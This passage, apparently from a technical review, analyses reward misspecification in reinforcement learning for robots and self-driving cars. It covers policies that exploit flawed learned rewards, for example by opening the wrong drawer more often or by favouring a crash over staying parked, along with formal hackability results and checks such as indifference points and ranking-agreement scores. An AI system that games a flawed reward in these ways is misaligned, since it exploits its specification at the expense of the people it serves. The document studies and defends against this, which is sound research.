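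Causal confusion also remains an open problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the learned reward may depend on colour instead of size. The researchers asked for a short reason with each preference, such as "because it avoids collisions", and used it to guide the fitting. The resulting rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from existing methods when conditions changed.

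The newest result shows that training on a learned reward can make a policy succeed more often while also making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that was supposed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Further training on Robometer, a recent vision-language reward model, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased both. When they trained the policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

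Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer. The success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the fault. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to about 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because the robot achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise.

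Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under that penalty changes the frequency of each outcome as follows:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore a larger change. The driving figures below are invented to illustrate the formula, with β = 0.3:

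| Outcome | Frequency before | Score | Frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 20% | 0.8 | 51% |
| Arrival after a dangerously close pass | 15% | 0.7 | 27% |
| Car gets stuck | 65% | 0.2 | 22% |

The reward separates safe trips from all others without error. Dangerous trips still become almost twice as common, because they score far above trips in which the car gets stuck and replace some of those stuck trips.

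Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict failures before training. In a second task, a robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy next to it. They examined the starting policy in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in only one. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

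### How closely must a reward match the true one?

These experiments show that particular rewards failed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when is it impossible for an improvement under one reward function to be a setback under another? Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

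J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same expected return, easily meets this condition, but it can't be used to train a useful policy.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation. It also requires the set of available policies to contain an open set. Roughly, this means that at least one policy in the set would stay in the set if its action probabilities were all changed slightly, in any combination. Under these conditions, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies in the same order.

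The reason is that the expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the other. Because the set of policies is open, it contains a policy that makes this change. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in each state, does not avoid the problem, because both sets contain open sets.

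The three drives, with their returns of 10, 0 and −50, show how a small error in the learned reward can change which policy training favours. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the crash −40. It still ranks the three drives correctly. But a policy that completes 82% of its trips and crashes on the rest has a true expected return of 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × (−50) = −0.8, so the car should stay parked. Its expected return under the learned reward is 0.82 × 10 + 0.18 × (−40) = 1, so training would favour driving.

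The theorem does not measure how much harm this would do, so a loss of 0.8 counts as much as a disaster. The definition of hackability also covers policies that training is very unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under that definition, hacking occurs only if the optimal policy for the learned reward has a lower true return than a chosen reference policy. An imperfect reward can therefore pass if it still leads to an improvement over the reference policy.

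*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem as a special case of a broader result that also covers learned simulators. If the available policies contain an open set, a simulator that ranks them differently from the real environment will also rank some pair in the opposite order, unless all policies are equally good in the simulator or in the real environment. Developers who train a car on a learned reward in a learned simulator could therefore face such reversals from both the reward and the simulator.

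### Why ranking is easier than optimising

Skalse and colleagues found an exception for finite sets of policies. For almost any such set and any true reward, there is a non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently from the true one but never reverses a preference. It may, for example, treat two policies as equal when one is slightly better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the visit frequencies of the policies must not all lie on a single line.

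The learned reward with the −40 crash shows why the number of candidates matters. Suppose an engineer uses it to choose between three finished policies. One stays parked, one completes 90% of its trips and one completes 60%, and every trip not completed ends in a crash. Their true expected returns are 0, 4 and −14, and their learned returns are 0, 5 and −10. The order is the same, so the engineer picks the right policy. But training can also produce the policy that completes 82% of its trips, which the learned reward ranks above staying parked even though its true expected return is lower.

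Tests on real robots show the same gap. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of physical robots. The best ones ranked complete attempts well enough to choose between them or to filter training data. Their scores during an attempt were less reliable and often kept rising after the robot had undone its earlier progress. Standard tests can miss this. A program that only tracked elapsed time got a perfect score on one common measure, which checks whether later frames score higher.

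Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to be more accurate the harder a policy is optimised against it. A reward used to choose between a few attempts only has to rank them correctly. Rewarding a policy at every step gives it many chances to find movements that look like progress but are not, and none of the evaluators they tested was good enough to be used this way.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a safe, controlled setting, then validating those policies before deployment. They also suggest limiting how far a policy can be optimised.

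### Evidence from outside simulation

Tien, Chen, McKinney and their colleagues ran their experiments entirely in simulation. Tien and McKinney generated their preferences from benchmark rewards. These experiments show clearly why the policies failed, but not how often a reward fitted to real drivers would fail the same way. Luo and colleagues also trained their policies in simulation, but confirmed the main result on a physical arm. Liang and colleagues used real recordings to test how well reward models evaluate behaviour, but didn't train new policies on the scores.

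None of these works reports a road incident traced to a learned reward. They are laboratory and theoretical studies that did not examine crash reports or vehicle recalls, so such incidents may still have happened. Tracing one would also be difficult, because investigators would need the developer's reward function and training records to tell a bad reward from other causes, such as a failure to detect a pedestrian.

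## Does the reward prefer a parked car to a crash, and how much risk does it accept?

Almost everyone would rather have a car stay parked than crash. If a reward function gives the crash a higher return, engineers can tell that it has a flaw without knowing the true utility. They can also calculate how often a car could crash before the reward function would favour leaving it parked, and compare that rate with the crash rates of human drivers.

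Knox and colleagues developed both tests as part of a set of eight sanity checks. These simple checks can expose a flaw in a reward function but cannot prove the function right. They applied them to reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. The sample included every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, plus several from specialist driving venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers behind those ten for information missing from the publications.

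| Check | What the engineer looks for | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that it does no harm | Flaw |
| Preference ordering | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | Flaw |
| Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people have | Flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | Flaw |
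| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the reward | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Repeated tuning of the reward until a policy behaves well | Warning |
| Incomplete specification | A publication that omits details such as when an episode ends | Warning |

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

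The preference-ordering check tests whether G(A) is lower than G(B) when people agree that drive A is worse than drive B. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. They presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, except in unusual circumstances.

Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison. In the tenth task, the cars apparently could not collide. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of those seven came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. Of the eight intended for ordinary driving, six gave the crash a higher return.

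The returns below are the estimates of Knox and colleagues for four of the nine:

| Reward function | Success | Parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 2017 | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| CIRL, a camera-based driving system, 2018 | 36,000 | 0 | 16,900 |
| Hierarchical planner, 2020 | 549.6 | −3,711.2 | 174.8 |
| Intersection crossing, 2018 | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |

The CARLA reward adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for a crash that destroys the car. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car makes up the penalty in two steps, or a fifth of a second.

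The 2020 planner fails mainly because its reward penalizes waiting so heavily. A parked car loses reward at every step for being below the desired speed, and those losses add up over the six-minute time limit, while a crash ends the episode and stops the losses.

The reward for crossing intersections ranks waiting above crashing, but only because the time limit is short. The penalty for waiting is 0.01 every fifth of a second, which adds up to 1 over the 20-second limit. After about 202 seconds, waiting would be penalized as much as the crash, so the same reward function would fail the check with a four-minute limit.

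To get these figures, Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, route lengths and how well the car drives before it crashes. They generally assumed very good driving, which raises the return of a drive that ends in a crash. But the margins are wide. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashed after only 50 metres would still earn a higher return than a parked one. They also added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount in training.

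All four rewards give the highest return to a successful drive, so a policy that can finish safely will do better by finishing than by crashing, even if the order is wrong. The flaw matters when the car cannot drive safely, for example in heavy snow, because setting off still earns a higher return than staying parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a similar case in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the total penalty for waiting is larger than the penalty for a collision, the car may drive into the obstacle.

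A reward function can pass this check and still accept a very high risk of crashing. If the CARLA reward had a collision penalty of 502, for example, the crash would have a return of −1 and rank below the parked car. But driving would still rank above staying parked even if only two trips in 1,000 succeeded and the rest ended in a crash.

### Finding the indifference point

The indifference-point check measures how much risk a reward function accepts. It compares a safe option with a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one. If the safe option ranks between the two outcomes, some probability of success makes the gamble and the safe option equally good. This is the continuity axiom of utility theory. For driving, the indifference point p satisfies

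G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

In the three-drive example, the returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so p = 50/60 = 5/6, the 83% threshold from earlier. Knox uses the same returns in his slides in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. He points out that people would rank a car that crashes on one trip in ten below the parked car, but this reward ranks it above.

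Few people have a clear idea of what an acceptable p would be, so Knox and colleagues convert it into the distance driven per crash:

distance per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash. In the example, the car completes five trips for every crash and drives half of another, for a total of 5.5 trip lengths. If each trip is 10 km, the car crashes once every 55 km.

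The intersection reward has almost the same indifference point, 0.835, but each trip is only about 20 metres long, so it accepts a crash every 0.11 km. The only other reward that passed the ordering check belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its indifference point is 0.962, and with trips of 40 metres it accepts a crash about every 1.02 km. The seven rewards that rank the crash above the parked car have no indifference point, because they favour driving even if every trip ends in a crash.

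### How the results compare with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for several groups of American drivers. Their lowest estimate was for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit. They multiplied that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of how much drinking raises the risk. All nine rewards accept more frequent crashes than this. LeTS-Drive is the strictest, and it still accepts a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. Given LeTS-Drive's distance, that ratio puts the teenagers' estimate at about 2,000 km per crash.

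These groups give only a rough idea of the risk society accepts. The law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the limit presumably lies between the two. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to rewards for short, difficult manoeuvres, because it uses averages over all roads and people probably crash more often per kilometre at intersections. But a factor of 2,000 is too large for this to explain.

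*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent human crash rates from two 2023 studies, one giving 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and the other 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. City driving is harder, but the two studies may also count different events, because drivers do not report every minor collision to the police.

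The table shows the crash return that would place the indifference point at each distance, for 10 km trips with a return of 10 for success and 0 for staying parked:

| Distance per crash | Share of trips completed | Crash return needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 km (the three-drive example) | 83.3% | −50 |
| 2,000 km (rough estimate for a drunk teenager) | 99.5% | −1,995 |
| 24,800 km (San Francisco) | 99.96% | −24,795 |
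| 500,000 km (an illustrative target) | 99.998% | −499,995 |
| 800,000 km (police-reported, United States) | 99.999% | −799,995 |

Successful trips in this example earn 1 per kilometre, so the crash return has to cancel the value of nearly all the driving between one crash and the next. The necessary return is 32 times as large with the national benchmark as with the San Francisco one.

A single crash return also gives a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian the same value. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise simple collision penalties for this, and add that a penalty's size is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of every other term. One remedy is to make the penalty grow with speed, as LeTS-Drive does with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Knox and colleagues assumed a collision at about 5 km/h. At 50 km/h, with their other assumptions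 unchanged, the distance per crash would rise from 1 km to about 87 km. An engineer should therefore repeat the check for several kinds of crash, using the human crash rate for each kind where one exists.

### Driving rewards since 2020

The ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail date from 2017 to 2020. Later designs use many of the same components. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms.

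The reward in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a prominent example, fails the ordering check by design. It gives the car one point for each per cent of the route it completes, with reductions for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts one point, so a car that crashes halfway has a return of about 49, compared with 0 for a car that never moves. The main penalty for crashing is the loss of the remaining 50 points, which a parked car doesn't earn either.

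Researchers who use CARLA's usual driving score to choose between policies could also rank a car that crashes above one that stays parked. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction. A parked car gets 0, while a car that crashes halfway gets more than 0 unless the factor is zero.

*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the collision penalty to 20 or half of the reward collected so far, whichever is smaller. A car that has collected 30 loses 15, so it always keeps at least half of its reward after a crash. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 200 for a collision. A car at 8 m/s gains about 7.9 per step, so 26 steps of driving offset that penalty. The reward also subtracts 200 for each step in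 which a collision appears imminent, so the total penalty for a crash depends on how long the danger lasts.

Cornelisse and colleagues use a reward that gives a car 1 for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. If a collision ends the drive, the returns are 1 for success, 0 for staying parked and −0.75 for a crash. The reward then passes the ordering check, but its indifference point is a success probability of 0.75/1.75 = 3/7, or 1.25 trip lengths per crash. In their simulator, however, a car can continue after a collision. A car that collides once and still reaches its goal gets 0.25, so it ranks above a parked car.

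*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With these final rewards alone, the indifference point for a crash into a vehicle is 10/35, or 0.9 trip lengths per crash. The car also earns reward for speed and progress, which can raise the score of a trip that ends in a crash. Another problem is that the penalty for leaving the road is 15, the same as for hitting a pedestrian and more than for hitting a car.

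Even a large collision penalty may not make the reward prefer a parked car to a crash. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), the reward subtracts 500 for a collision and adds 200 for arriving. But it also subtracts the difference between the car's speed and 5 m/s at every step, so a parked car loses at least 5 per step. Leaving aside the reward for progress, 100 steps of waiting lose at least as much as a collision. Episodes end if the car stays slow for too long, so whether parking scores higher than crashing depends partly on how soon that happens.

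Cornelisse and colleagues use their reward to train simulated road users for testing self-driving software, not to train cars that carry people. Their policy drove far more safely than its reward required. On 10,000 unseen scenes, it reached the goal 99.8% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.44%. A low indifference point does not predict frequent crashes, because a crash still scores lower than a safe arrival.

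But the reward does affect the result when safety and progress conflict. Suppose a cautious policy arrives on 80% of trips and runs out of time on the rest, while an assertive one arrives on 90% and crashes on 10%. With a return of 1 for arriving and −0.75 for a crash, the assertive policy wins by 0.825 to 0.8. With the returns of 10 and −50 from the three-drive example, the cautious policy wins by 8 to 4.

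### The dispute over heavy collision penalties

The main argument for a small penalty is that a heavy one could teach a car never to move. A policy crashes often early in training, so if a crash has a return of −500,000, almost any change that makes the car drive less will improve its score. The policy may learn to stay parked and never gain the experience it needs to drive well. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and note that it would be correct to judge the current policy not safe enough to drive.

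Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty at one point for this reason. They argue that, early in training, a larger penalty would punish the car for starting to drive. They also saw a policy learn to stay parked, although a heavy collision penalty was not the cause. They compared their own reward with Roach, a popular older one that adds separate terms for speed, position and direction. When they increased the number of samples used for each update from 256 to 1,024, the driving score under the Roach reward fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not drive, because it could collect the rewards for position and direction while standing still. With their own reward, the score rose from 21 to 38, and it reached 64 after much longer training.

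This is good evidence that a reward can fail the ordering check and still train a comparatively strong policy. It does not show that the crash penalty has to be small, because Jaeger and colleagues changed the whole reward, not just that penalty.

Some designers penalize every time step to discourage the car from standing still. The 2024 latent-reinforcement-learning reward, for example, includes a constant of −0.1 per step for this purpose. This lowers the return of the parked car, and if waiting lasts longer than a drive that ends in a crash, it also makes a crash less bad relative to staying parked.

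Knox and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the true reward function defines the task, so it should not change to suit a policy that is still learning. Developers can instead begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or give the car temporary help, such as a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its full value as the car improves.

The three-drive returns show how such a schedule might work. With 10 for success and 0 for staying parked, a policy that completes 60% of its trips does better by driving only if a crash returns more than −15. At 90% the limit is −90, at 99% it is −990, and at 99.9% it is −9,990. Developers could raise the penalty as the policy passes each stage. If they raised it too early, the car might stop driving. If they stopped training too soon, the policy would suit a more lenient reward than they intended.

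Starting with a competent policy is easier now than it was in 2020, because many developers use reinforcement learning only to refine a network that already imitates human drivers. This weakens the objection but may not remove it, because Cornelisse and colleagues say that the best driving policies from reinforcement learning still crash far more often than people do. A reward that required human-level safety would therefore rank those policies below a parked car. That ranking is right for deciding whether to put them on public roads. When training in a simulator, where crashes harm nobody, developers have good reason to use a smaller penalty for a while, as long as they judge the result with the full one.

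Knox and colleagues did not test their proposed schedule. They leave learning from a reward that passes the shaping, ordering and indifference-point checks to future research.

### Applying the checks to a learned reward

Knox and colleagues applied their checks only to hand-written rewards, but they suggest that the checks could also partly evaluate learned ones. With a written formula, an engineer can estimate a return from a few facts, such as the car's speed and the route's length. A neural network needs its full input at every step, so the engineer would have to record or simulate successful, parked and crashed drives, run the network on each one and add up the rewards. Using many drives of each type would make sense, because the network may rank one crash correctly and another incorrectly.

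Crashes are the hardest part to check because the network's training data contains few of them. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the human drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic scenes, rarely or never collide or leave the road. Yang and colleagues note that examples of drivers recovering from mistakes are also scarce in training data. The network's rewards for a crash are therefore mostly extrapolation. If the engineer simulates the crash, the images may also look unlike real ones, which may affect the result.

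Small errors can add up over a whole drive. Suppose a learned reward is too high by 0.2 at every step while the car is moving. Comparisons between equally long clips of moving cars would not reveal the error. Over a 300-step drive that ends in a crash, it adds 60 to the return, raising it from −50 to 10, so the crash scores higher than the parked car.

The arbitrary scale of a learned reward is not a problem, because rescaling does not move the indifference point. An arbitrary constant added at every step is a problem. If it is large enough, it can make the crash the best of the three drives, and even a smaller constant that leaves their order intact can change the accepted risk. For example, if the successful and parked drives last 600 steps and the crash lasts 300, adding 0.1 per step moves the indifference point from 55 km per crash to 85 km, and subtracting 0.1 moves it to 25 km. The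 result is therefore meaningful only after engineers settle how long each drive lasts and what reward applies after it ends.

Even then, a reward learned only from comparisons is unlikely to reflect how much risk people accept, because comparisons cannot distinguish a large gap from an even larger one. If the reward for a successful 10 km trip is 3 higher than for a parked car, an indifference point of 500,000 km per crash requires the reward for a crash to be about 150,000 lower than for a parked car. The comparisons don't push the network towards such a number, so the indifference point depends mostly on fitting details that nobody chose with risk in mind.

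Engineers could respond by adding a hand-written collision penalty to the learned reward and using the check to set its size:

penalty = (distance per crash / trip length − 0.5) × [G(success) − G(parked)] + G(crash) − G(parked)

Suppose the learned returns are 14 for success, 2 for staying parked and 5 for a crash, so the crash ranks above the parked car. For 10 km trips and a target of 500,000 km per crash, the crash penalty would be 49,999.5 × 12 + 3, or about 600,000. The engineer would have to recalculate the penalty after every refit, because the learned returns may change.

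A penalty this large can also shrink during training. Some reinforcement learning software clips rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Knox warns about clipping with an example in which a collision gives a reward of −1,000,000 and reaching the destination gives 1. If the software limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision gives only −1. With a return of 0 for staying parked, the accepted risk rises from one crash per million or so trip lengths to one crash per 1.5 trip lengths. The engineer therefore has to run the check on the rewards the learning algorithm receives, after any clipping.

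Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks, which they think are hard to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They call for an automatic method and suggest starting with existing programs that search for traffic situations likely to cause accidents. These programs could supply many of the crashes that recorded driving lacks, but people would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

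## How well does the reward agree with people's rankings of drives?

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests a reward function on only one pair of drives. People can rank many more drives, and engineers can count the pairs that the reward function orders the same way people do. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues turned this count into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It doesn't require the true utility because it compares the reward function with a person's ranking.

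### How the score works

A person first ranks a set of items. Each item is either a trajectory or a gamble between trajectories, such as a 90% chance of a safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. The engineer then ranks the same items by their return, or by their expected return in the case of gambles. A pair of items is concordant if the two rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The coefficient combines the counts with Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings that allows for ties:

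score = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of concordant pairs and Q the number of discordant ones. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person ties. The score ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. The person may leave some pairs uncompared, but the method assumes their answers are consistent, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C can't rank C above A.

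Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the three drives, a success (return 10), a parked car (0) and a crash (−50), plus a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a crash. The gamble has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks success first, then the gamble, the parked car and the crash. A person would probably put the parked car above the gamble. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

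Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Muslimani and colleagues show that potential-based shaping in endless episodes doesn't change it either, provided the two items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. If those distributions differ, some potential could reverse the pair's order. Without discounting, the earlier potential based on the kilometres left, set to zero wherever a drive ends, adds 10 to the return of every 10 km drive but only 2 to that of every 2 km drive. Two 10 km drives keep their order, but a 10 km drive may move above a 2 km drive that people ranked higher.

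Rankings of whole drives can also expose an error that comparisons of equally long clips miss. In the earlier example, a constant of −0.25 per step changed the returns to −140 for success, −150 for the parked car and −125 for the crash, which became the highest. The gamble's expected return became −138.5. Only one pair, success and the parked car, stayed in the right order, so the score fell to −0.67.

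### Why a high score can hide a dangerous error

The misordered pair in the driving example is the dangerous one, because the reward function ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above one that stays parked. The score gives this pair no extra weight. A second reward function that gives 10 for success, 11 for staying parked and −500 for a crash also misorders one pair and scores 0.67, but it would produce a car that never sets off. If the person had compared 100 pairs and the first reward function had misordered only the dangerous one, its score would be 0.98.

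Even a perfect score depends on which gambles the person ranked. The table keeps success at 10 and the parked car at 0, and changes only the return for a crash:

| Crash return | Expected return of the gamble | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 (tied with the parked car) | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |
| −500,000 | −49,991 | 1 |

The reward function with a crash return of −100 ranks every pair as the person does, yet on 10 km trips it permits a crash about every 105 km. Testing for a standard of 500,000 km per crash would require the person to judge gambles in which about one trip in 50,000 ends in a crash. Few people have reliable intuitions about risks that small, so the indifference-point calculation is a better way to check how the reward function treats them.

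### Does the score help people choose a reward?

A score can help engineers choose between several imperfect reward functions, even if it can't show that any of them is safe. Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 people who had studied or worked with reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4×4 grid world with food and water in the corners. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It can't eat while thirsty and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so it has to keep returning to the water.

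The researchers showed participants a ranking of 12 recordings and told them that a domain expert had made it. In each round, participants chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. A choice counted as successful if policies trained on the chosen reward function outperformed policies trained on the other. The success rate was 0.65 when participants saw only the reward functions and 0.93 when they also saw the coefficients. Adding a plot of how the two rankings differed raised it to 0.95, and 73% of participants liked this version best. One said the plot showed exactly which recordings were ranked differently, which an engineer would also need to know to find a dangerous pair.

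The researchers ranked the recordings by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking an expert to rank them. They later used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the ranking contained no human error and followed the same standard as the correct answers. The gap between the two options was also often large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The study shows that people struggle to judge a reward function from its weights, and that the score helps them if the ranking is right.

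Twelve recordings were enough for a fair estimate in this small world. Across 54 reward functions, scores from 12 recordings had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 recordings. The researchers mixed poor, middling and good behaviour because recordings from a narrow range can miss errors elsewhere. Twelve drives would probably cover much less of what a car encounters.

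### Tuning eight weights by hand

In a 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues used a harder task and real human judgements. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with each clip's return under their current weights. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

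Policies trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower. But the groups were very small. In the group without the coefficient, policies trained on one person's reward function landed successfully 99% of the time, while those trained on the other four people's reward functions never did.

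The individual results show how loosely the coefficient tracked success. These are six of the 11 participants:

| Saw the coefficient while tuning | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |

An engineer who picked the reward function with 0.73 over the one with 0.62 would have made a bad choice. Neither this study nor the 2025 one asked anyone to rank gambles, the kind of item that revealed the error in the driving example, so we don't know how well the coefficient works for them.

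### Training a reward to maximise the score

Tuning by hand remained slow even with the coefficient, and participants who had it still changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward functions to maximise the coefficient directly. A plain count of pairs is no use for this, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all comparisons of

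y × tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient if there are no ties.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it handles confident mistakes. Suppose α is 1 and the learned reward puts the wrong trajectory ahead by 3. The pull towards correcting this mistake is about 1% as strong as for a tie under Soft-TAC, but almost twice as strong as for a tie under cross-entropy. Soft-TAC therefore largely ignores answers that clash badly with the rest, which helps if those answers are errors. The researchers prove that, for very large α, random errors do not change which reward function is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and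 some available reward function fits all the correct answers.

Because Soft-TAC tolerates mistakes in people's rankings, it may ignore a person's correct ranking if the learned reward confidently ranks a crash above a safe drive.

Soft-TAC did about as well as cross-entropy or better. In Lunar Lander, its policies landed on the pad in 70% of attempts and cross-entropy's in 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two were almost equal on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On Reacher, a simulated arm, Soft-TAC had a return of −23.3 and cross-entropy −30.6, but policies trained on the benchmark reward reached −3.5. The clearest gain came in Gran Turismo 7, where Soft-TAC cut the average best lap from about 278 seconds to 271. The preferences for that test came from lap times rather than human judgement.

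### A short test that can guarantee alignment

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a test with few questions that only an aligned robot could pass. They call a robot aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the human's.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as progress and collisions. Take a situation in which action a is best for the human and action b is worse. Let Φ(a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best policy, and let Φ(b) be the same for action b. A robot with weights w′ agrees with the human about this choice if

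w′ · [Φ(a) − Φ(b)] > 0

Each inequality rules out half of the possible weights. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot is aligned if, in every situation, its weights satisfy the inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and linear programming can remove them. The engineer can check the remaining inequalities directly if the robot's weights are known, or turn them into questions about which of two trajectories the robot prefers.

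In one grid world, an island surrounded by water, the human's reward function gives 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary square and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot. The first checks whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and the second checks whether it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

A driving test could be just as short if the world were simple enough. Suppose a car can either stay parked or make a trip that ends in a crash 0.1% of the time on dry roads and 20% of the time on ice. People want it to drive on dry roads and stay parked on ice. A reward function that favors both of these choices will always lead to the right decision in this world. The returns for the three drives pass this test, because a trip is worth 9.94 on average on dry roads and −2 on ice, compared with 0 for staying parked. But if rain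 made 10% of trips end in a crash, the car would still make the trip under the same reward function, which is the error in the example that scored 0.67.

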